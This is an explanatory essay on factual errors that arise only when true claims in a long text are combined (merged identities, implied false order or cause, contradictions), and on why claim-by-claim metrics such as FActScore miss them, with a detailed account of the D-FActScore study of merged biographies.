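# Factual errors that appear only when the claims in a long text are read together

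## How a text can be false when each of its claims is true

A cross-claim error is a false or contradictory message that comes from how a text combines its claims, and that a reader cannot find by checking any one claim alone. A claim here is a short statement carrying one piece of information. Philosophers of language have long distinguished what a speaker says from what a hearer concludes. This distinction became a practical problem for computer scientists when language models began to write long answers, because the usual way to measure the accuracy of such an answer is to split it into claims and check each one against a source such as Wikipedia. That method works well for finding wrong dates and made-up awards, but much worse for finding errors that come from how true claims are combined.

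The following text is invented, as are the person and the firm in it. Suppose that every sentence is true.

> Ruth Varga joined Tarn Meters in 2009. The firm lost its largest customer in 2014. Varga became chief executive in 2015. Sales rose in each of the next three years. The firm lost money in all three. Varga left in 2019 to teach engineering.

The reader gets a fair picture of an insider who took over a struggling firm, increased its sales at a loss, and left to teach. A small change to the text could make that picture misleading.

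Suppose a second Ruth Varga, a novelist, published her first book in 2016. Adding "She published her first novel in 2016" after the third sentence would make the text describe the two women as one person. This error, entity conflation, occurs when a text attributes facts about two or more people or things to a single one.

Removing two dates and swapping two sentences can also make a text false. For example, the edited text might read, "Varga became chief executive. The firm lost its largest customer." Both events happened, but the reader will think the customer left under Varga, when it had left the year before she took over.

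A text can imply the wrong cause even when it gives events in the right order. Without its last few words, the example would end "The firm lost money in all three. Varga left in 2019." The reader would suppose that Varga lost her job because of the losses, but in the invented story the owners had begged her to stay.

A text contradicts itself if it says that Varga left the company in 2019 and then closes with "Since leaving in 2017, Varga has taught at a university," because she cannot have left in both years. If an out-of-date business directory gives 2017 and the company's filings give 2019, a checker who compares one sentence with the directory and the other with the filings will pass both.

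Finally, deleting only the sentence "The firm lost money in all three" leaves five true statements. Together they imply that the firm lost its best customer, got a new chief executive and recovered, but it did not recover.

### Claim-by-claim checking

Claim-by-claim checking, also called decompose-then-verify, misses the errors in these altered texts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built its best-known version, *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and scored each biography in four steps.

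1. Extract the claims. Annotators, starting from a draft by a language model, broke the biography into what the paper calls atomic facts. "Bridget Moynahan is an American actress, model and producer" becomes four of them. A biography of 110 to 155 words yielded 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model that wrote it.
2. Find evidence. The annotators used the English Wikipedia. In the automated version, a search program retrieves passages from it.
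3. Judge each claim. The annotators marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. In the automated version a second language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. Average the verdicts.

The average is the text's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Write *y* for the text, *A* for the list of its claims, |*A*| for their number and *C* for the knowledge source, the body of text against which the checker works. Then

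f(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ I[*C* supports *a*], summed over every claim *a* in *A*,

where I is 1 if *C* supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the mean of f over all the prompts that it answered; refusals do not count.

The Varga text contains seven claims, since its last sentence makes two (she left in 2019, and she left to teach engineering). All seven have support, so the score is 7/7, or 100%. If a typo has her joining in 2011, the score drops to 6/7, about 86%. The version with the other woman's novel attributes it to the wrong person but still scores 8/8, because each of its eight claims has support somewhere in the source. The formula checks each claim separately, so it misses this error.

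Human annotators were a little less strict about this separation than the formula. They could mark a claim irrelevant because it depended on an unsupported earlier claim. Judging by the published percentages, irrelevant claims stay in the total and so lower the score. But the annotators' rule applies only when an earlier claim is false, and the merged Varga text has no false claims.

Later systems keep the same basic design. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages: splitting the text, replacing pronouns and incomplete names with full names, retrieving passages, and evaluation. The evaluator builds a probabilistic graph rather than asking a yes-or-no question. The graph links claims to passages and passages to one another, so that a reliable passage can outweigh a doubtful one. As described in the paper, it has no links between claims.

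Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the score: that whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of the source neither conflict nor overlap. The third assumption fails for Varga's two leaving dates. It can also fail on Wikipedia, where Min and colleagues found an article whose table credits a film director with one debut award for a film while its text credits him with "various" awards for it.

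The number of claims found in a text depends on the extraction method. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared several methods on the same set of sentences, and the totals ranged from 7,475 claims with VeriScore to 29,036 with DnD. Because the number of claims, |*A*|, is the denominator of the score, two careful teams can give the same text different scores even if they agree on every fact.

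Min and colleagues published low scores in 2023: 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. O'Connor (2025) reproduces results from that work in *Factuality*, a set of university course slides, and says that scores are much higher today.

A text is faithful if it agrees with its given sources, and factual if it agrees with the world. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) uses a definition of the first kind, in which a text aligns with a source if all the information in the text appears accurately in the source, without contradiction. If a summariser is given only the out-of-date directory, a summary in which Varga leaves in 2017 is faithful but wrong, while one that gives 2019 is right but unfaithful. FActScore measures agreement with one source, which approximates factuality to the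 extent that the source is reliable. Errors of combination can make a text unfaithful as well as false. For example, a summary that puts the events of a novel in the wrong order misreports the novel, even though each event is in the book.

### What counts as a cross-claim error

A text contains a cross-claim error when three conditions hold:

- an ordinary reader with no outside knowledge of the subject takes a certain message from the text;
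- the message is false, or contradicts itself;
- the message comes from two or more claims together, with their order and wording, and no single claim conveys it.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies biographies that merge two people with the same name, such as one that combines a swimmer and an American football figure, both named Dick Hanley. The test is how many people of that name a reader would identify from the paragraph without relying on prior knowledge. These errors violate what the paper describes as the assumption that "as long as each claim is factual, the combination of those claims ..."

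If an error depends on what a reader infers, the same text can mislead one reader and not another. An accountant who knows Tarn's books will not believe the story of a recovery, so annotators who know different things may disagree in good faith about whether the text contains an error. This seems hard to avoid, because a false order or a false cause exists only in what somebody takes the text to mean.

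Some cross-claim errors can occur when every claim is true, and others cannot. A text can merge two identities, or imply a false order, cause or recovery, even though good evidence supports each claim. The falsehood then lies only in the combination, so more evidence about the individual claims will not reveal it.

Self-contradictions are different because at least one of the statements must be false. A perfect checker with a perfect source would find the false one without comparing the statements. Real checkers and sources can let both through, for the sort of reason shown by Varga's leaving dates. The extraction step doesn't prevent this either. The extraction prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025), the system on which FactCorrector builds, includes the rule that "atomic statements may contradict one another". This is sensible if the aim is to record what the text claims, but it leaves the contradiction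 for a later stage to find. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes independent verification as working well for short answers but becoming brittle in long ones, where claims interact.

O'Connor's slides include a borderline case, a biography of Bridget Moynahan that gives her birthplace as Binghamton, New York, and a little later as Springfield, Massachusetts. A checker with her Wikipedia page will presumably mark one birthplace as unsupported. A reader who has only the text can tell that at least one birthplace is wrong, but not which.

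Several other faults resemble cross-claim errors but need different remedies. The simplest is a single false claim, such as the 2011 joining date, which claim-by-claim checking is meant to catch.

A claim may also be too vague to check. "Varga was a much-loved boss" can't be judged true or false, either alone or alongside other claims. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the extraction method VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, while an earlier method, SAFE, filters claims by relevance, and VeriScore's designers argue that SAFE's filter also removes many checkable claims.

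Some texts are incomplete without being false. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England that reports her removal from the line of succession but not how she regained her place and became queen. Its precision is high but its coverage is poor. The reader will probably notice the gap, since the first sentence calls her queen. The shortened Varga text leaves no visible gap, and the reader assumes a recovery.

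The build-up of ordinary mistakes is the easiest of these faults to confuse with the real thing. Take a text of 50 claims, each 98% likely to be true, and suppose that the claims are independent. The chance that all 50 are true is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, about 36%. Nearly two texts in three therefore contain something false, though the expected factual precision is 98% and every claim, taken singly, looked like a safe bet. Nothing has gone wrong with the combination here. On average the text holds one false claim, and a careful check would find it. (Independence is a simplification. Min and colleagues found that precision falls towards the end of a biography, and they suspect that early mistakes breed later ones.)

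### What a text states and what it leads a reader to believe

Readers make many connections within a text that a list of its claims does not record. One is coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". Anyone who knows English learns something from the sentence, but to identify fully what the speaker has said, one must also know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. Claim extractors replace the pronoun with a name, but this does not help with Varga, because two women share the name. "Ruth Varga published her first novel in 2016" is true of the novelist and false of the woman the text has been describing, and the extracted claim no longer shows which of them the name refers to in the text.

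Readers also supply discourse relations, the links between statements such as cause, contrast or sequence. Sometimes a word marks the link, as in Grice's example "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." On his account, the speaker has said that the man is English and that he is brave, but has only indicated that the one follows from the other. The sentence would not, strictly speaking, be false if it did not follow. Not everybody will share that intuition about "therefore", but a program that splits the sentence into "he is an Englishman" and "he is brave" drops the word, so, as on Grice's account, a faulty inference would not make the sentence false.

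More often no word marks the link between two claims. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the sentence "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it helped cause the decision. If John had decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are still true, but the reader has the order wrong. One of Grice's rules of conversation, "Be orderly", helps explain this. People expect a speaker to tell things in a sensible order, which for events is usually the order in which they happened.

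Splitting can strip such a link away. O'Connor's slides reproduce a model answer from a widely used splitting prompt. The original sentence has a parkway opening "after just under a year of construction and almost two decades of community requests." The prompt turns it into three facts: the parkway opened in 2001, it opened after just under a year of construction, and it opened after two decades of requests. A reader of the original notices how long residents waited for something so quick to build, and that contrast is in none of the three. (The word "almost" has gone too.)

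Grice calls what a speaker conveys without saying it implicature. In one of his examples, a reference for a philosophy post says only that Mr. X's command of English is excellent and his attendance at tutorials has been regular. The reader knows that the writer taught Mr. X and could have said more, and so concludes that Mr. X is no good at philosophy. This conclusion, drawn from the two claims together and from what the reference omits, could be false even if both claims are true, because in Grice's account the truth of what someone says does not guarantee the truth of what they implicate.

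Grice also gives a test for telling what is implied from what is stated. A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature without contradicting anything said. "The firm lost money in all three. Varga left in 2019, though the owners begged her to stay" is consistent, so her being forced out was only implied by the original text. "Varga left in 2019, though she did not leave" is a contradiction, because her leaving was stated. Since implicatures can be cancelled, a writer can often correct a false one by adding a true sentence, without removing any.

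Chan and colleagues define misleading content as factually correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public messages, treats misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, notes that splitting a text may preserve its truth but not its implicature.

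A single claim can carry a misleading implicature, so not every such implicature is a cross-claim error. Jennifer Saul's definition of lying, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, requires that speakers say something they believe to be false and take themselves to be in a setting where they vouch for its truth. She sets aside slips of the tongue, metaphor, irony and the like. President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", escapes the definition if the affair was over by then and he meant "is" in the present tense. The audience heard a denial that there had ever been an affair. That is misleading, but a checker could see the problem by asking what that sentence alone suggests.

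*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021), a lecture to statisticians, describes another category that fits machine-written text better than lying does. Negligent misleading is making a claim that is likely to mislead without taking enough care to prevent it, even with no intention to deceive. One of Saul's real examples is a chart of COVID-19 cases by county that Georgia's health department published in May 2020. Each number on it matched its date and county. But according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *COVID-19 Data Misrepresented by Georgia Health Department*, the columns ran from the highest case counts to the lowest instead of by date, so all five counties seemed to show two weeks of steady decline. Saul finds it hard to see how the design could be anything but knowingly misleading. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Where does Sunday take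 place twice a week?*, a department spokeswoman blamed an error in how the chart sorted dates. Either way, the chart had the same effect on someone reading it from left to right.

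## Why checking claims one at a time misses these errors

Anyone who looked up the numbers on Georgia's chart one by one would have found nothing wrong with it. To go from there to "the chart is accurate", they would need the assumption that Chiang and Lee found behind claim-by-claim checking, that true claims make a true text. The assumption rests on four premises:

1. A text says no more than its extracted claims say together.
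2. A claim means the same alone as it does in its text.
3. Any page of the knowledge source may support any claim.
4. A checker may judge the claims separately and average the verdicts.

People who build checkers accept these premises because evidence is easier to find for a short claim than for a paragraph. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting statements into parts improves checking, using eight language models and three datasets. Telling a model to split a statement before judging it raised average accuracy by 0.1 points on one dataset and lowered it by 2.1 and 0.5 points on the others. When the models also had to say whether the source supported, contradicted or did not mention each part, and to point to the evidence, accuracy averaged 2.3 points above the baseline. So splitting seems to improve accuracy when it helps a model match claims with passages.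 None of this requires the four premises to be true of a whole text.

### How each premise fails

The idea that a text is the sum of its claims comes from philosophy. In Bertrand Russell's account, all other facts are made up of atomic facts, each of which gives a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) combines this with a school of analysis descended from Donald Davidson, which breaks a sentence into very small statements joined by "and". Eliav and colleagues similarly treat a sentence as equivalent in meaning to the smaller facts it contains, taken together, provided those facts all share "a consistent interpretation".

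That condition is what fails when a text merges two people. Write T(*x*) for "*x* is called Ruth Varga and ran Tarn Meters" and N(*x*) for "*x* is called Ruth Varga and published a novel in 2016". The merged biography tells the reader that one woman did both:

∃*x* (T(*x*) ∧ N(*x*)),

where ∃*x* means "there is somebody, *x*, such that" and ∧ means "and". Splitting the biography into claims gives two statements instead:

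∃*x* T(*x*) and ∃*x* N(*x*).

Both claims are true, one of the executive and the other of the novelist. The merged statement is false because nobody did both things. Splitting the text into claims drops the requirement that they be about the same person. Readers rarely need to check this within a single sentence, but someone has to check it across a whole biography, and a program that looks at one claim at a time can't.

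False order, false cause and the story of Tarn's recovery also break the premise that a text conveys no more than its claims, because in each case the reader learns something that is in none of the claims. The premise can fail even for short statements. Two of the *CLATTER* researchers read a small sample by hand, 40 statements for each of two models, and judged that the extracted parts covered everything in the original 92% of the time for one model and 95% for the other. The problem also extends beyond stories about people. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking isolated claims cannot show whether a machine-written account of a research field keeps the field's organisation. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), reviewed 121 works and found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim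 into atoms preserves the conditions under which it is true.

Definitions of a claim often assume that it means the same thing on its own as it does in the full text. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists context independence among the properties of an atomic claim, meaning that a checker can judge it without the surrounding text. Chiang and Lee give an example that can't be judged this way. "Dick Hanley passed away on December 16, 1970" is true in a biography of the football figure and false in a biography of the swimmer. A model given only this sentence has to return the same verdict in both cases, so one verdict must be wrong.

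Dick Hanley's biography also shows the problem with letting any page support any claim. The swimmer's page supports the birth in 1936 and the footballer's page supports the death in 1970, but no single page supports both. Chiang and Lee point out that citations do not solve this, because every sentence can cite a page that supports it while the paragraph describes a man who never lived. Self-contradictions such as Varga's two leaving dates can get through in the same way, because each date can have its own source.

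Averaging has a careful defence in Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, which is about scientific claims rather than machine-written text. Romero proposes four axioms:

- The score of a statement lies between 0 and 1.
- A score of 1 stands for the best fit with the facts that the evidence supports under the chosen criteria, and 0 for the worst.
- The score of several equally relevant statements joined together is the mean of their scores.
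- A numerical statement scores 1 minus its distance from the measured value, after dividing that distance by a suitable scale (and counting anything above 1 as 1).

Romero also shows how an average can mislead. Suppose somebody predicts a resistance of 10 ohms and the measured value is 100. With 100 ohms as the scale, the prediction scores 0.1. If the report also contains nine exact measurements of marks on the specimen holder, the mean rises to (0.1 + 9) / 10 = 0.91, though the prediction is no better. Romero proposes weighting each statement by its relevance to the question. He adds that a high average does not show that every indispensable condition holds, and that taking the lowest score may be better when every part must reach some minimum.

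There is some evidence that this matters for machine-written answers too. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared ordinary answers with versions in which the key information was missing or wrong. Measures that scored the whole response were best at detecting these flaws.

Romero's rule also requires that the parts be distinct and jointly consistent, that none follow from the others, and that there be only one way to divide the whole into them. A biography in which Varga leaves in both 2017 and 2019 fails the consistency condition, so the rule would not score it at all. FActScore has no such condition, so a 30-claim biography with this contradiction still scores 29/30, about 97%, if the checker finds the wrong date.

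### Two arrangements of the same claims

Suppose Tarn Meters lost its largest customer in 2014 and two senior engineers resigned later that year. Varga became chief executive in 2015 and closed a factory in 2016. Here are two short accounts of these events, both without dates.

> Tarn Meters lost its largest customer. Two of its senior engineers resigned. Ruth Varga became chief executive. She closed the older of its two factories.

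> Ruth Varga became chief executive of Tarn Meters. She closed the older of its two factories. Two of its senior engineers resigned. The firm lost its largest customer.

In the first account, Varga takes over a firm in trouble. In the second, she seems to cause the trouble by closing a factory and so driving out the engineers and then the customer. A program that extracts claims and replaces the pronouns gets the same four claims from both. The company's records support all four, so both accounts score 4/4. If only one engineer had resigned, both would score 3/4. All 24 possible orders of the four sentences get the same score.

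This holds for any method that scores a text by combining separate verdicts on its claims. Let v(*a*) be the verdict on a claim *a*, which depends only on the claim and the knowledge source. Let the score of a text be g(v(*a*₁), …, v(*a*ₙ)), where g is any rule that ignores the order of the verdicts, such as the mean, the minimum, the product, or an average weighted by the importance of each claim. Two texts with the same claims get the same verdicts and therefore the same score, so no cut-off on the score can separate a fair account from a misleading one that makes the same claims. A better language model or a larger search index doesn't help, because the two scores are the same even when every verdict is correct.

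If all the claims are true, shuffling the text does not change the output of g, even if g takes order into account. The verdicts are all ones in any order, so the output can depend only on the number of claims.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) estimates the chance that an AI agent has completed a task. It breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into sub-claims, treats the claim as equivalent to all of them together, and multiplies the confidence in each. Multiplying seems to judge the text as a whole, but with 95% confidence in every claim, it gives both accounts of Tarn the same score of 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

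King and colleagues acknowledge that the product is an approximation, since the chance that several claims are all true generally depends on how they bear on one another. The four separate figures show only that this chance is between 80% and 95%. But knowing the exact figure would not help with Tarn. "All four claims are true" is the same event for both accounts, whatever the order of the sentences, so the probability that the method is trying to estimate is the same too.

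Romero's theory has the same property by design. An earlier rule averaged statements two at a time, so scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 could give 0.375 or 0.625 depending on which two were combined first, though the logical content was the same. Romero instead averages all the parts at once, which gives 0.5 in either case. He notes that reordering, regrouping or repeating the parts changes nothing. This is right for a list of resistances, because order doesn't affect the meaning of a logical "and", but it is wrong for a story, where readers infer the order of events from the order of the sentences.

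Suppose every correct text in a test has a misleading partner with the same claims. A method that checks claims one at a time would give both texts in each pair the same score. Its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct text above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, would then be exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Zheng and colleagues built a test of roughly this kind by reordering true events, and FActScore's AUC-ROC was 50.45%. A small departure from 50% is not surprising, because a real extractor will not produce quite the same list of claims from both versions of a text.

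### Could the links be claims too?

The argument depends on the two texts making the same claims, and a defender of claim-by-claim checking can reject that. They could say the second account of Tarn also claims that the firm lost its customer after Varga took over. An extractor that included this claim would list five claims, one of them false, and the account would score 4/5. It could also list implied claims about identity ("the Ruth Varga who ran Tarn is the Ruth Varga who wrote the novel") and cause.

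This objection is partly right. Russell's atomic facts include relations between individuals, and logic allows a list of claims to contain "A happened before B". Human annotators have also long judged whether the links between statements are correct. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), which classifies errors in machine-written summaries, has one category for a wrong order or connection between statements and another for a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing clear.

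Some extractors already try to keep such links. *VeriFact* (2025) includes a step that looks for relations of time, cause, comparison and expansion missing from the extracted facts. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a system that returns a list of atomic claims, a logical formula connecting them, and a list of any causal links. An extractor that drops a "because" or "after" stated in the text has made a mistake that a better extractor would fix.

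Unstated links are harder to check, partly because there are so many of them. Among 30 claims there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and the 26 to 41 claims typical of the FActScore biographies form 325 to 820. A checker that tested all 435 pairs and wrongly flagged 2% of them would raise about nine false alarms per text. Averaging would also hide the real errors, since a text with one false causal link among its 30 claims and 435 links would score 464/465, or 99.8%.

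These figures overstate the problem for some links. Checking the order of 30 events takes only 29 comparisons, each between one event and the next. To check identity, one can sort the claims by person, and a text seldom has many people of the same name. Causal links are harder to check, because either member of a pair might be the cause, and the two may not be in neighbouring sentences. Conclusions that rest on several statements are harder still, because 30 claims contain 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion groups of two or more. The false story of Tarn's recovery depended on at least three statements (the lost customer, the new chief executive and the rising sales) and on the absence of a fourth.

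Enough computing power might make all this practical. The more serious difficulty is deciding which of the possible links a text asserts. The second account of Tarn never states that the firm lost its customer because the factory closed, but some readers will infer it and others won't. Sentence order isn't a reliable guide either, since "Two of its engineers had already resigned" can come after the sentence about the factory closure without misleading anyone.

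*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of political tweets, helps explain why readers disagree. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves one of its steps unstated. Readers who already accept the missing step make the inference without noticing the gap, while those who do not accept it can see the gap and question the connection. So a reader who believes that closing factories drives customers away may not notice that the account of Tarn left anything out. Language models are presumably affected in the same way, since their reading of a text also depends on assumptions. An extractor that records too few links will miss the error, and one that records too many will mark a text as false for something its author never meant.

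Even if the extractor finds the right link, someone still has to check it. Order is often easy to check by comparing two dates. Cause is harder, because the source may not address it. Few company histories record that a customer did *not* leave because of a new chief executive, so the false link would be marked "unsupported", the same verdict that a true but undocumented link would get. A checker can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false link. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a model accepted a statement with several parts on evidence for only some of them. Similarly, a hasty checker might accept "Tarn lost its largest customer after Varga took over" after confirming only that the customer left and that Varga took over.

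The objection is right that a list of claims can record how the claims are connected, if somebody first reads the whole text and writes the connections down. The order of events is the most promising case, and Zheng and colleagues have built a checker that tests the order as well as the events. But much of the original appeal of splitting a text into claims was that nobody had to judge the text as a whole. An extractor that has to find the unstated links takes over the hard part of the checker's work.

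### Why contradictions are different

When two claims in a text contradict each other, at least one is false, and a perfect checker with complete evidence would catch it. Contradictions get past claim-by-claim checking because of faults in the evidence. The argument about arrangements doesn't apply to them, because reordering the sentences of a consistent text can't produce two incompatible leaving dates.

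If the source has nothing on when Varga left, a checker marks both dates unsupported, and a reader of the verdicts cannot tell a text that contradicts itself from one that covers obscure matters. Kekatos and colleagues complain that automated checkers routinely treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence that it is false, and they want systems to distinguish "refuted" from "unsupported". They also propose that a checker guarantee it has considered every relevant document in a stated collection up to a stated date. That would not fill gaps in the collection, but it would show whether the collection contained counter-evidence.

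The evidence for different claims may also come from different times. An article from 2016 supports "Varga is chief executive of Tarn Meters", and a university web page from 2020 supports "Varga teaches engineering full time". A text that makes both statements in the present tense contradicts itself, assuming nobody does both jobs at once, even though a source supports each statement. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports that such mismatches in time can significantly affect results when a checker searches the open web.

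Finally, the sources may disagree, as the directory and the company's filings do about when Varga left. Official statistics can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Kekatos and colleagues give the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", which a checker can't verify without knowing the population, the measure and which revision of the data the writer used. If a report gives a fall of 10% on one page and 8% on another, a checker might find support for each in a different release.

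In principle, a checker can find a contradiction without any evidence by comparing the claims with one another. This can take up to 435 comparisons for a text of 30 claims, but the checker doesn't have to guess what the text implies, because both contradictory claims are already on the list. The same comparison would find nothing wrong with the second account of Tarn, because its four claims are consistent with one another.

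## Two people merged into one biography

Comparing a text's claims with one another won't expose most merged biographies, because the facts of two lives often fit together. When Chiang and Lee asked Llama-13b-chat, a language model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley, it combined a swimmer's birth in 1936 with a football coach's death in 1970. Those dates are believable together because a person could die at 33 or 34.

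The model did not invent either date. Chiang and Lee used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches passages and a language model writes from them.

1. The search program took the query "Tell me a bio of Dick Hanley" and returned the five best-matching passages, each 100 words long, from a copy of Wikipedia. Several people have that name, so the passages could come from several people's pages.
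2. The model received the passages with their page titles. Its instructions were to write a "concise biography of the person" using only those passages, and to cite them.
3. The model picked facts from the passages and joined them into one account.

Each step worked roughly as intended, but the instruction to write about "the person" is worded as if there were only one, and no step checks this. The titles included labels such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model had the information it needed to tell the men apart. Pages on the open web seldom have such labels.

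A merger can also happen in the middle of a sentence. Another biography in the study begins with John Hemming, a historian and explorer of the Amazon, born in Vancouver in 1935. It then has him study at Clapham Grammar School before earning a degree in mathematics and physics at Magdalen College, Oxford. The school belongs to a second John Hemming and the degree to a third. A historian with a physics degree is unusual, but few readers would check. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the FActScore is 100%.

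Chiang and Lee detect mergers by counting the people a reader would think a text describes and comparing that with the number of people whose Wikipedia pages supplied the facts. A reader of the Hemming biography would identify one person, but its facts come from the pages of three. For a paragraph about two men named Joseph F. Smith, both counts are two, because it introduces one as a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and the other as a politician from Pennsylvania. Mentioning several people with the same name is harmless if the reader can tell them apart.

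### Checking each person against one page

Chiang and Lee turned this idea into a score, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambig"), which they calculate in five steps.

1. Extract the claims, as for FActScore.
2. Group the claims by the person a reader would take them to be about, going by the text alone.
3. Link each group to one real person. The automatic version picks the person whose page supports the largest share of the group's claims.
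4. Check every claim in the group against that person's page and no other.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

Suppose the claims *A* of a text *y* fall into groups *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and *C*ᵢ is the part of the knowledge source about the person linked to group *i*. Then

D(*y*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σᵢ Σ I[*C*ᵢ supports *a*], where the inner sum runs over every claim *a* in *A*ᵢ.

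The only change from FActScore is that *C*ᵢ replaces *C*, the whole knowledge source.

The merged biography of Ruth Varga has eight claims, seven about the chief executive and one about the novelist's first book. A reader would take all eight to be about one woman, so they form a single group. The group is linked to the executive because her page supports seven of the claims and the novelist's page supports one. The claim about the novel then counts as unsupported, so the score is 7/8, whereas FActScore gives 8/8.

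If the sentence about the novel instead reads "Another Ruth Varga, a novelist, published her first book in 2016," the reader perceives two women, so there are two groups, each with its own page. The facts are the same, but the score rises to (7 + 1) / 8, or 100%, because the wording no longer misleads the reader.

The Hemming biography has a FActScore of 100% but a D-FActScore of 71%, so 29% of its claims are not supported by the page of the one man it seems to describe.

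### How often models merged people

To find out how common the error was, Chiang and Lee built a dataset called AmbigBio from 500 ambiguous names, drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belongs to 4.6 Wikipedia entries on average, but the five retrieved passages covered only about 2.2 of them. Five models from 2023 wrote biographies from those passages.

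Freelance fact-checkers then annotated 100 paragraphs from each of three of the models. They counted the people they could identify, linked each to a Wikipedia page, and judged about 21 claims per paragraph. The table shows the averages, with scores in percent.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader identifies | People in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
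| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama-13b-chat's paragraphs nearly always seemed to be about one person but used facts about 1.7 people on average. Its score falls by 16.4 points when each person's claims have to come from that person's page, while Tulu's falls by 8.7. As a result, Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the paragraphs and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling namesakes apart. A developer choosing between the two on FActScore would have picked the model that more often merged different people into one.

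ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each namesake in its passages, which is why its two counts nearly match. It still lost 6.2 points, though some of that loss may not come from merging. The annotators could use any Wikipedia page for FActScore but only the linked person's page for D-FActScore, so a true claim recorded only on the page of the person's football club, for example, would pass FActScore and fail D-FActScore. This may also explain some of the other two models' losses, but their counts of people show that merging was common.

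Two annotators labelled the same paragraphs in only 10% of cases, or ten paragraphs per model, so the evidence that the annotations are reliable comes from a small sample. They agreed on the number of people in 90% of those paragraphs for Llama, 90% for Tulu and 100% for ChatGPT, but on only 74% to 85% of the verdicts for individual claims. Agreement therefore seems easier to reach on how many people a paragraph describes than on whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The high agreement on the number of people matters because the grouping step, which depends on what a reader perceives, might have been the weakest part of the method.

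### The automatic version

Paying people to annotate every paragraph is expensive, so Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version. Given four worked examples, the language model GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and groups them. The program then links each group to a person and has ChatGPT check the claims against that person's page.

On the same 300 paragraphs, the automatic D-FActScores were 96.3 for ChatGPT, 86.4 for Llama and 88.5 for Tulu. They rank the models in the same order as the human scores, but each is 4.2 to 8.0 points too high. The automatic FActScores were also somewhat off. For Llama, the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore is 8.9 points by the automatic method and 16.4 by the human one, so the automatic method captured only about half of the gap. For Tulu it captured most of it, 7.3 points out of 8.7.

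The program counts people well. Its average for each model was within 0.1 of the annotators' average, and the two counts for individual paragraphs had a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). For the D-FActScore of individual paragraphs, the correlation was 0.75 overall but only 0.51 for ChatGPT. Most of ChatGPT's scores lie between 90 and 100, so small disagreements matter more. The program is therefore probably weaker at checking claims than at grouping them. Min and colleagues had already found that automatic checking of this kind can give higher scores than human annotators do.

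Chiang and Lee used the automatic version to score all 500 names and test two possible remedies. The first was a bigger model. Llama-70b-chat scored 86.4, while the 13b version, with less than a fifth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 86.0. The larger model included facts about more people per paragraph, 2.1 instead of 1.6, but still did not separate them properly.

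The second remedy was to add worked examples with ambiguous names to the prompt. Each example paired passages about several namesakes with an answer that described only one of them. This did not reliably help. Llama-13b-chat improved from 83.2 to 86.0 and ChatGPT from 94.3 to 95.2, but Tulu fell from 90.2 to 88.5 and Vicuna, the fifth model, from 88.9 to 87.7.

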